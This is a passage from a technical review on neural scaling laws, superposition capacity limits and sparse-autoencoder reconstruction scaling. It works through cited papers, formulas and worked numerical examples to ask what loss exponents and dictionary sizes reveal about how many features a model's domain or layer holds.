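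The exponent can also be unaffected by most of what a domain contains. Sharma and Kaplan built teachers that added up two or three separate functions, each with three inputs of its own. The dimension of the data was the sum of the functions' dimensions, but the exponent was that of a single function. On this theory, a domain with a thousand independent parts could have the same exponent as a domain with one.

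Bahri and colleagues found something similar with real images when they merged the 100 object labels of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories. The exponent for training data did not visibly change, although the task required fewer distinctions. Adding random noise to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a related collection, changed the exponent a great deal.

### The exponent as a frequency tail

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as knowing how to continue a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and models learn the most frequently used quanta first.

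In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one quantum, and the i-th most common quantum is needed with probability

$$p_i = \frac{i^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

where ζ(1+α) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b without the right quantum and a with it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

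$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{i>n} p_i \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the model lacks. It is approximately the area under x^(−(1+α)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters learns n = N/C of them, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

With α = 1, for example, 61% of predictions need the most common quantum. A model with ten quanta lacks the one it needs for 5.8% of predictions, and a model with a hundred lacks it for 0.6%, so having ten times as many quanta reduces the loss to about a tenth.

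Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen by training networks on 500 artificial subtasks with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at some network size, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. But when they varied α, the measured exponent for parameters was lower than the theory predicts for small α and higher for large α. So even on data built to fit the theory, the exponent gives only a rough estimate of the subtask frequencies.

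For real text, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured an exponent α of 0.083 in the Pythia models, which implies that frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To check this, the paper took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, so the result supports the theory only weakly and can't distinguish between published exponents.

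A quantum is also a piece of computation rather than a feature, and it may use several features. The loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, as if each token depended on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

### One language, two exponents

In an appendix, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suggest that model exponents might reveal how often features occur, an idea they call "highly speculative". They cite two exponents for language. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published 0.07 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published 0.34 in 2022, in a study known for its Chinchilla model. The formulas above turn these into very different pictures of the same domain:

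| | α = 0.07 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension, from 4/α | 57 | 12 |
| Frequency of the i-th quantum | proportional to i^(−1.07) | proportional to i^(−1.34) |
| Predictions that need a quantum beyond the first million | 37% | 0.8% |
| Quanta needed to cover 90% of predictions | about 100 trillion | about 500 |

The dimensions differ by a factor of five and the numbers of quanta by a factor of about 200 billion. Any feature count based on an exponent is subject to this uncertainty, which is far larger than any plausible difference between code and prose.

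Part of the gap may come from how researchers fit the curves, since the same models could yield either exponent. The fit that gave 0.07 has no constant term, so it treats the whole loss as reducible, while the fit that gave 0.34 subtracts an irreducible loss first. Suppose the irreducible loss is 2 and the reducible loss is 0.5, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.34. The reducible part is only a fifth of the total, so over a short range of model sizes the total falls with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.5/2.5, or 0.068.

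### A model that contains both theories

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats the two theories as special cases of one model. In this model, the possible inputs form a grid, and two neighbouring inputs are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Brill places the links at random and applies percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. When links are scarce, the grid breaks into many separate clusters, which correspond to quanta. With enough links, one giant cluster dominates, and the network has a single surface to resolve.

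Unlike the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, each cluster takes gradual learning, because it is itself a surface with some dimension D. The network has to divide its capacity among the clusters. If the k-th largest cluster gets n_k units of capacity, the total loss is

$$L \propto \sum_k k^{-(1+\alpha)}\, n_k^{-c/D}$$

where c is 4 for networks that make piecewise linear approximations. The best division puts each new unit where it reduces the loss most. Suppose one cluster is 100 times as common as another, the rare one has a single unit, and c/D is 1. A second unit for the rare cluster becomes the better investment only when the common one has 14 units. If c/D is 3, so that clusters are easier to learn, this happens when the common one has 4.

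Easy clusters therefore leave more capacity for rare ones. When c/D is much larger than α, the loss falls as N^(−α), so the exponent reflects the frequencies. When it is much smaller, the loss falls as N^(−c/D), so the exponent reflects the dimension.

The exponent of the loss curve alone doesn't show which case applies. A value of 0.34 could mean that α is 0.34 and the clusters are easy to learn, in which case a hundredfold increase in capacity lets a model learn a hundred times as many clusters. It could also mean that α is 1 and the clusters have about 12 dimensions, in which case the same increase lets the model learn only about 22 times as many. A similar calculation applies to SAEs, which also have to divide their latents between common and rare features.

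Simulated data matched Brill's predictions, but the test used a nearest-neighbour predictor instead of a neural network. For high-dimensional data, percolation theory gives α = 1 and D = 4 at the point where a giant cluster first appears. The exponent this predicts for language models depends on whether capacity is proportional to the number of parameters or to the width of the layers, which Brill leaves open. The first assumption gives an exponent of 1, about three times the Chinchilla figure, while the second gives 0.387, which is close to that figure.

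### Exponents measured by domain

Henighan and colleagues' 2020 comparison of domains is still the widest. The table adds two results for code from 2025, which come from different papers with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*. Luo, Zheng and colleagues trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models on seven programming languages and fitted one formula to the combined loss on writing code and translating it between languages.

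| Data | Exponent for parameters | Constant term in the fit | 4/α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | no | 57 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Image captions | 0.037 to 0.039 | no | 103 to 108 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | yes | 25 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | yes | 17 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | yes | 31 | Henighan and colleagues |
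| Video | 0.24 | yes | 17 | Henighan and colleagues |
| Code | 0.49 | yes | 8 | Luo and colleagues |
| Code, including translation | 0.22 | yes | 18 | Yang and colleagues |

The exponents imply that captions are more complex than language in general, which is hard to believe. The two text rows also can't be compared with the others, because their fits have no constant term. The fairest comparison is between mathematics, images and video, for which Henighan and colleagues used nearly identical models. The exponent for mathematics falls between those for the same photographs at 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 pixels, so by this measure images are simpler than mathematics at the lower resolution and more complex at the higher one. The mathematics consisted of problems generated by a computer program, so its exponent may not apply to proofs or textbooks.

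The exponents for code disagree by more than a factor of two. The estimates also depend on which formula is fitted, as the study by Luo and colleagues shows. The standard formula gives code an irreducible loss of 0.22. A more flexible one, Farseer, gives an irreducible loss of zero and fits the same 117 models better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. Farseer has no single exponent for data. Over the range of model sizes in the study, its data exponent falls from about 0.35 to 0.18, which would raise the implied dimension of code from 11 to 22.

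Luo and colleagues also compared code with natural language. Code had a lower loss, and larger models improved more on code than on natural language. But code needed much more data. With a fixed amount of computation, a model did better with 150 training tokens per parameter than with the 20 usually recommended for natural language. They attribute this to repetition, since a model has to train on a lot of routine code before encountering anything new. Code can therefore seem like a small domain if its size is judged by the effect of larger models, but a large one if it is judged by the effect of more data.

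The code results also help test the two theories. The manifold theory predicts the same exponent for parameters and for data. In the quanta theory, a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, and the exponent for data should be α/(1+α). With an exponent of 0.49 for parameters, the quanta theory predicts 0.33 for data. Luo and colleagues measured 0.30, which favours the quanta theory. But Yang and colleagues obtained 0.69 for data and 0.22 for parameters, which fits neither theory. The language results are no clearer. From the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, the quanta theory predicts 0.25 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, but a reanalysis that Brill cites raised it to 0.37.

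Yang and colleagues also fitted each programming language separately, using 420 models. Python had the largest exponents, and Rust had notably smaller ones. Under either theory, the larger exponents make Python the simpler language, with a lower dimension or fewer rare skills. Yet Python had the highest irreducible loss of the seven languages, which Yang and colleagues take to mean that it is the most complex. They describe the training data as a parallel corpus, with versions of the same programs in different languages. If so, the differences come mostly from how each language expresses a program, and are weak evidence of how many concepts programming involves.

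Another problem is that some exponents carry no information about the domain. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for models of molecules, and infers a dimension of at least 7.4. The exponent for parameters was about 1, for which the formula would give a dimension of 4. The paper instead attributes this exponent to what Bahri and colleagues call the variance-limited regime, in which a network is already so wide that the remaining error comes from random variation between training runs. In that regime, the mathematics of averaging determines the exponent, regardless of the domain.

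### Power laws without a list of features

Loss also measures how well a model can compress data, because a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Henighan and colleagues therefore interpret the reducible loss as how much further a better model could compress the data. By this measure, models with a billion parameters had learned almost everything there was to learn about 8 × 8 images. But the measure is in bits, and one feature may save many bits or hardly any, so we can't convert it directly into a number of features.

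*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from how the correlation between tokens weakens with distance and how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Researchers can measure both properties without a model of skills. The paper also reviews cases in which power-law scaling arises from data that contains no power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues found it in models trained on random walks on graphs, and a 2025 study found that superposition can produce it by itself.

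Superposition could produce a power law through geometry. The squared overlap between two random directions in a layer of width d averages 1/d. Doubling the width halves this overlap, so any loss from interference between features falls as a power of the width, regardless of how frequent the features are. We could not infer the number of features from an exponent produced this way, because it would describe only the layer's capacity to keep them apart.

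### Why the exponent gives no total

The exponent depends on the model as well as the data. Some evidence suggests that the model's effect is weak. Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier work in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, had very similar exponents. But Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent for data rose with the width of the network until the width reached a critical value. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than 50 papers and reports that multimodal models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, often depart from the standard laws.

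Training schedules and tokenisation also affect the scaling curve. The same survey describes models of 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters that rival models of 7 to 13 billion because of better training schedules. If only the small models in a series are trained this way, the curve flattens and the domain appears larger. Researchers usually measure loss per token, so the choice of tokens affects it directly. The best vocabulary size also grows with the model, so a series with one fixed vocabulary may give a different exponent from one that uses the best vocabulary at each size.

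Even a perfectly measured exponent would not give a number of features. In the manifold theory there is nothing to count, since a network can always divide a continuous surface more finely. The quanta theory does have a list, but the derivation assumes that it never ends. If the list stopped after M quanta, the loss would be

$$L_n \approx a + B\,(n^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}) = (a - B M^{-\alpha}) + B\, n^{-\alpha}$$

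where B stands for the constants in the earlier formula. This is still a constant plus a power law with the same exponent. The finite list only lowers the constant, and a researcher who fits the curve would take that constant for the irreducible loss. Working out M would require a separate measurement of a, the true unpredictability of the data. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of this for language, even with the largest models of the time.

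A power law that continues up to the largest model shows that the model has not reached the end of the list, so M is larger than the number of quanta it has learned. But that number depends on C, the number of parameters each quantum takes up, which the loss curve does not determine. A model with a billion parameters would have learned 10 million quanta if each takes 100 parameters, and 100,000 if each takes 10,000.

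## How many features fit in a layer

A loss curve that keeps falling can show that a domain has more features than a model has learned, but it doesn't set a maximum. The number of features that fit in a layer of width d is limited by how many directions the layer can keep apart, which is far more than d. Tighter limits apply to the number of features active at once and to the number of features a model has enough parameters to compute.

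### Nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a coin toss sets each of the d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d. Each product is then +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so most of them cancel. The typical overlap is 1/√d, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

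Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard inequality to limit the probability of an overlap larger than some value μ:

$$P(|\text{overlap}| > \mu) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

M directions form M(M−1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below M² times the exponential term. If that product is no more than 1, at least one suitable set of directions must exist. This guarantees room for

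$$M \approx e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

directions. With μ = 0.1, which means angles between 84° and 96°, the guarantee covers about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192. Doubling the width squares the number.

Some overlap is unavoidable once the number of directions, M, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, a 1974 result that the largest overlap in any set of M directions is at least √((M−d)/(d(M−1))). In 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.011 for twice as many directions as dimensions, and it stays below 0.016 however many directions there are. Wide layers therefore have room for many features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) estimates that 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

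### The limit on active features

Even when every pair of features overlaps only slightly, the overlaps can add up to a false reading. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps by 0.1 with an absent feature, the absent feature's reading could be as high as 10, compared with the 1 that each active feature contributes to its own reading.

Recovery requires different combinations of active features to produce different activations. If two different codes with K active features each produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and produce an activation of zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) rules this out by requiring every code with up to 2K non-zero entries to produce an activation whose length is at least a fixed fraction of the code's length.

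Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, shows that suitable random directions meet such a condition when

$$d \gtrsim K\log\frac{M}{K}$$

We can then recover the features exactly by finding the code with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activation. The right-hand side is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose K features from M, which is why a larger inventory requires so few extra dimensions.

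With K = 100, K ln(M/K) is about 920 for a million features and about 1,610 for a billion, so a thousand times as many features need only 1.75 times as many dimensions. Doubling K to 200 with a million features raises the figure to about 1,700, a larger increase than multiplying M by a thousand.

The condition leaves out a constant factor. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that this factor is about 2 for random directions and typical sets of active features with positive strengths. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could then carry about 247 active features from an inventory of a million, or 129 from an inventory of a billion. The layer's width therefore limits K far more than M.

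### What the next layer can read

These figures assume a search for the best code, which a single layer cannot perform. A layer only multiplies the activation by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to each result. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for a fixed linear readout to recover every feature's strength to within an error ε, whichever K features are active.

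If no overlap exceeds μ, then K active features cause an error of at most Kμ. Setting μ to ε/K keeps the error within ε. The formula for random directions then gives a width of about 4K² ln(M)/ε², which grows with the square of K. Garg and colleagues proved that any arrangement of directions needs a width of at least order (K²/log K) log(M/K), so no other arrangement does much better. Adding a constant and an activation function to the readout does not help much either.

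The requirement is much lower if the active features are a random set, because their overlaps partly cancel and the interference grows with √K instead of K. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved that a layer can recover random sets with up to about d/log M active features, apart from a constant factor. Li and colleagues found the exact constants for features that are either present or absent, stored along random directions and read by comparing each reading with a threshold. The required width approaches

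$$d \approx K\left(\sqrt{2\ln K}+\sqrt{2\ln(M-K)}\right)^2$$

as the numbers grow. The table applies the formulas to K = 100.

| Readout | Sets of active features covered | Width for M = 1 million | Width for M = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the code with the smallest total strength | Typical sets | 1,840 | 3,220 |
| One layer of thresholds | Random sets | 6,900 | 9,000 |
| Fixed linear readout with error up to 0.5 | Every set | 2.2 million | 3.3 million |

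The width in the last row is sufficient, though a better arrangement might need somewhat less. But real layers are so much narrower that a model with 100 active features probably misreads some combinations.

### Computing new features

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which takes more resources than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must detect which pairs of features are active together. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

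The design shares neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 from their sum, so it responds only when at least two of them are active. To check whether both features in a pair are active, the readout averages all the neurons connected to both. All of these neurons respond if both features are active, but otherwise only the few that are also connected to other active features do.

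For a fixed number of active features, about √M neurons are enough even when the inputs are in superposition, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of M^(2/3). The logarithmic factors are large in practice. In the version without superposed inputs, the required width grows with (log M)^8, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The obvious design would need 500 billion neurons for the same number of features.

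Interference builds up over many such steps. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct the errors, and conclude that a network of width d can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step, or about a million features for a width of 10,000.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves an upper limit by counting parameters. Suppose a network must be able to carry out any reordering of a million features, depending on how its parameters are set. There are 1,000,000! reorderings, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, this requires 2.3 million parameters, which would fill a square matrix about 1,520 wide.

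In general, computing M features of this kind takes at least on the order of M log M parameters, and a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons, that is roughly ten million features if the unknown constant is close to 1. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √M log M neurons, but it allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v2^v log M, and for ten active inputs v2^v alone is 10,240.

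The limit of n²/log n applies to a network that must be able to compute any list of features in any order. A collection of features that follows a rule can be larger. In the design by Hänni and colleagues, for example, about √M neurons compute some M²/2 pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limit because detecting all pairs is one fixed task that a short rule describes.

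Li and colleagues later worked out how much wider the stored activation must be for the next layer to detect all pairs directly. With K = 100 and a million features, their formula gives about 20,600 dimensions, compared with 6,900 for reading the individual features. The gap narrows as M grows relative to K. They gave every pair its own output neuron, so their result applies to the width of the stored activation and doesn't establish how few neurons can do the computation.

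Trained networks have shown far smaller gains than these designs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Shi et al., 2026) describes a network that learned to apply a simple function to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. The network used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. This happened when training penalised the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest.

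### Bits per parameter

Researchers have also measured how much information a parameter stores. A common method is to train models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and to increase the amount of data until the model can memorise no more. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used this method and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of the GPT family. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter using invented biographies. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports that their figure holds even when each parameter is stored as an 8-bit number.

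*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but the value depends on the model and its training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits when the model was trained on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits for a family of small transformers.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) argue that earlier work underestimated how much transformers can memorise. They trained one-layer models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest model that could recall all of them. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training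 and limited tuning.

This result is consistent with a fixed capacity per parameter. The parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every item in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. If the vocabulary is proportional to the number of facts N, the table has on the order of N log N parameters. The facts contain on the order of N log N bits, since each answer is a choice from that vocabulary, so bits and parameters grow at the same rate once the table is counted.

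The number of features a model can store is at most its capacity in bits divided by the number of bits each feature takes. A model with 8 billion parameters stores 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter and 29 billion at 3.6. If a feature takes 20 bits, roughly the minimum for a million features in Adler and Shavit's argument, the whole model has room for 0.8 to 1.4 billion features. If each feature needs separate directions for writing and reading, each made of 4,096 one-bit numbers, there is room for only 2 to 3.5 million. Nobody has measured how many bits a feature actually takes, so the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of about 400.

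Even with the lower estimate of parameters per feature, the number of parameters is a tighter limit than geometry. By the compressed-sensing formula with a factor of 2, a layer with about 4,600 dimensions could hold a trillion features if 100 were active at once. Computing a trillion arbitrary features would take about 40 bits per feature, or 20 trillion parameters in total at 2 bits per parameter.

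### What the limits mean for a domain

These limits depend on the model and are the same whether it is processing code or fiction. They limit how many features could fit, but a domain may contain far fewer. The 12 million live latents found in Claude 3 Sonnet are well within what geometry allows for a layer a few thousand dimensions wide, but this is not evidence that they are all separate features.

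Domains can still differ in how many dimensions they need, mainly because they differ in K, the number of features active at once. Suppose that prose has a million features, with 100 active on each token. By the same formula, a domain with twice as many features would need 8% more dimensions, while one with twice as many active features would need 85% more. A model could therefore run short of dimensions on a domain with few features if many of them are active at once.

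The number of parameters a feature needs may depend on whether its domain follows rules. A fact such as a person's date of birth can't be worked out from other facts, so it needs its own storage. But many distinctions in arithmetic or programming follow from a few rules, as the pairs in Hänni and colleagues' task do. A model might compute many such features with few parameters, although nobody has measured this difference between domains.

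Superposition also stops being useful when features are active too often. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that share one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If each is independently active with probability p, errors occur only when both are active and cancel out. Both are then misread, so the expected number of errors is 2p². Storing only one of the features gives an expected p errors. Sharing therefore produces one-fiftieth as many errors at p = 0.01, the same number at p = 0.5, and more above that.

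If all M features are active on every input and their strengths vary independently, the layer provides d equations for M unknown strengths. When M is larger than d, no method can recover them all. This limit fits the five-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which the network dropped three features when all five were always present. It may also help explain why some networks trained on algorithmic tasks show no superposition.

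Most domains probably have both constant and rare features. If 1,000 features are always active in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, they use up 1,000 dimensions and leave 3,096 for the rest. Out of a million rare features, about 180 can then be active at once, down from about 247.

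## Reconstruction error as the dictionary grows

Capacity limits restrict how many features a layer could hold. To estimate how many it does hold, researchers train SAEs with increasingly large dictionaries on the same layer and track the reconstruction error. One might expect the error to stop falling once the dictionary has a latent for every feature.

In a simple case, a researcher could read the number of features in a layer from a graph of reconstruction error against dictionary size. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, all equally common and equally strong. A dictionary of 500 latents can then account for half of the variance, and a dictionary of 1,000 for all of it, so the error falls in a straight line to zero at 1,000 latents and stays there. The curves from real language models flatten gradually, so the dictionary size at which they level off depends on what the researcher counts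 as level.

### The joint law for width and sparsity

Gao and colleagues fitted the first law that covers both the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k. They trained TopK SAEs on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and continued each run until the error stopped improving. Their measure of error is one minus the explained variance. The fit was

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

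The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term, the irreducible error, does not depend on n. With k = 32, the law reduces to

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

| Latents | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.199 | 0.507 |
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |

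Doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the reducible error, and halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. With k = 128 the curve is steeper, so halving the reducible error takes only 23 times as many latents. The irreducible error also falls, to 0.177. The law applies only when k is small compared with the layer's width, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that width.

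Reconstruction error can fall as the dictionary grows even if the SAE finds no new features. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary loosens the SAE's bottleneck. The choice of which 32 latents are active conveys about 330 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. The larger dictionary can therefore describe each activation more precisely even if many of its latents match nothing in the model.

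Larger dictionaries also need more training. The number of tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary with 1,000 times as many latents needs about 90 times as many tokens, so each latent gets about an eleventh as many examples on average. This scaling can't continue indefinitely, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

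### Larger models and the run with 16 million latents

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, keeping k at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

This could mean that larger models represent more features in total, or that they have more features active on each token, in which case a code with 32 entries leaves more of them out however many features the model has in total. The same uncertainty affects their finding that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct. They suggest that these tokens' activations contain more features, which would be a difference in K rather than in M.

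"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The compute ran out before this SAE converged, so the paper left it out of the fitted series. It is evidence that training at this scale is possible, but it doesn't show at what dictionary size reconstruction error stops falling.

The run also shows how much a dictionary's apparent quality depends on the measure used. The researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the reconstructions preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, but zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by this measure. With the reconstructions, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of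 its computation.

### Where the constant comes from

Gao and colleagues did not expect an irreducible error, since a large enough dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly. They included a constant for it because the fit was much worse without one. They tentatively suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension.

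With an exponent of 0.04, a dictionary ten times as large reduces the error by only 9%. Researchers could easily mistake such a slow decline for a constant over the range of widths they usually test. Shi and colleagues note that a constant from an extrapolated fit does not prove that any error is irreducible.

Another explanation is curvature. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted the law layer by layer, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They argue that an SAE with few active latents builds each activation from flat pieces, which fit a curved surface badly. For example, 12 straight segments around a circle of radius 1 miss it by up to 0.034, and 24 miss it by up to 0.009. The error falls as segments are added, even though they all approximate the same circle.

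Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces with independently chosen dimension and curvature. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature for 9%. Curvature better predicted the error remaining at the largest width, accounting for 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for dimension.

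There is less evidence from real models, because only six of the 68 layers had enough different dictionary sizes for a fit with a constant. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher constants, but this compares only three layers in each model. As with the loss curves of language models, the exponent also depends on whether the fit includes a constant. For the same SAEs at three layers of the smaller Gemma model, the exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a constant, a nearly twofold difference, but only from 0.38 to 0.40 with one.

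Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the remaining error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary. Such a dictionary could have a latent for every point on a curved surface, so curvature is better evidence that the error falls very slowly than that it can never fall below some level.

### Ninety-six runs on Llama

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the number of unique activations separately from the number of training steps. Earlier studies of dictionary size had mostly treated the two as a single quantity. They stored a fixed set of activations (a buffer) and trained SAEs on it repeatedly. The activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B on web text, and the SAEs had an average of 32 active latents per token. They did 96 runs, one for each combination of four dictionary sizes, three training budgets and eight buffer sizes.

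They fitted the explained variance with

$$EV = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N^{-\beta}$$

where D is the dictionary size and N is the effective number of activations. The ceiling E∞ is 0.760, A is 0.328, α is 0.486, B is 0.440 and β is 0.477. The term with D is the penalty for a finite dictionary, and the term with N is the penalty for limited data.

These values reproduce the measurements if D is in thousands of latents and N in millions of activations. For 16,000 latents and 1.28 billion activations without repetition, the width penalty is 0.328 × 16^(−0.486), or 0.085. The data penalty is 0.440 × 1,280^(−0.477), or 0.015. Subtracting both from 0.760 gives 0.660. If D were in single latents, the law would give about 0.74 for every width in the experiment, far from what the researchers measured.

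| Dictionary size | Explained variance from the law | Best measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.660 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 0.685 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 0.714 | 0.720 |

The law's typical error over all 96 runs was 0.0048. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it without the runs at the middle training budget, it predicted those runs with a typical error of 0.0031. When they instead left out the largest dictionary, the law predicted that dictionary's results well at the largest budget but less well at smaller budgets, where the dictionary had not finished training.

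### How many unique activations a dictionary needs

Repeating an activation is less useful than adding a new one. For a buffer of U activations that the SAE sees R more times after the first pass, the effective number is

$$N = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. It falls as the dictionary grows, from about 24 for 16,000 latents to about 8 for 128,000. For the largest dictionary, a buffer of 160 million activations used eight times is therefore worth about 910 million fresh ones. A buffer of 10 million used 128 times is worth only about 90 million.

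Repeating the buffer can't supply a feature that the buffer lacks. If a feature occurs on a share p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer of U tokens lacks it is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would be missing from 14% of buffers of 20 million tokens and from almost no buffers of 160 million tokens.

Koriagin and colleagues counted a buffer as large enough if training on it gave an explained variance within 0.005 of the best result for the same dictionary size and budget. At the largest budget, the smallest such buffer had 20 million activations for 16,000 latents, 40 million for 32,000, 80 million for 64,000 and 160 million for 128,000. The required buffer size grew in proportion to the dictionary size, at about 1,250 unique activations per latent. With 32 latents active at a time, each latent was active on an average of 40,000 of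 the buffer's activations. These thresholds are approximate because each buffer tested was twice as large as the one before.

This pattern held only when the training budget was large enough. With 128 million training activations in total, the three largest dictionaries all levelled off at 16 million unique activations, because the budget was too small for the larger dictionaries to use their capacity. A curve that flattens early may therefore reflect too little training.

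The amount of data required also depends on how quality is measured. With 64,000 latents and a budget of 640 million, explained variance levelled off at a buffer of 80 million. Automated interpretability scores, which test whether a written description predicts when a latent fires, levelled off at 160 million. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify texts, levelled off at only 20 million. Feature absorption did not improve steadily with more data and got worse in the two larger dictionaries tested. Reconstruction can therefore level off before the measures that matter for interpretation do.

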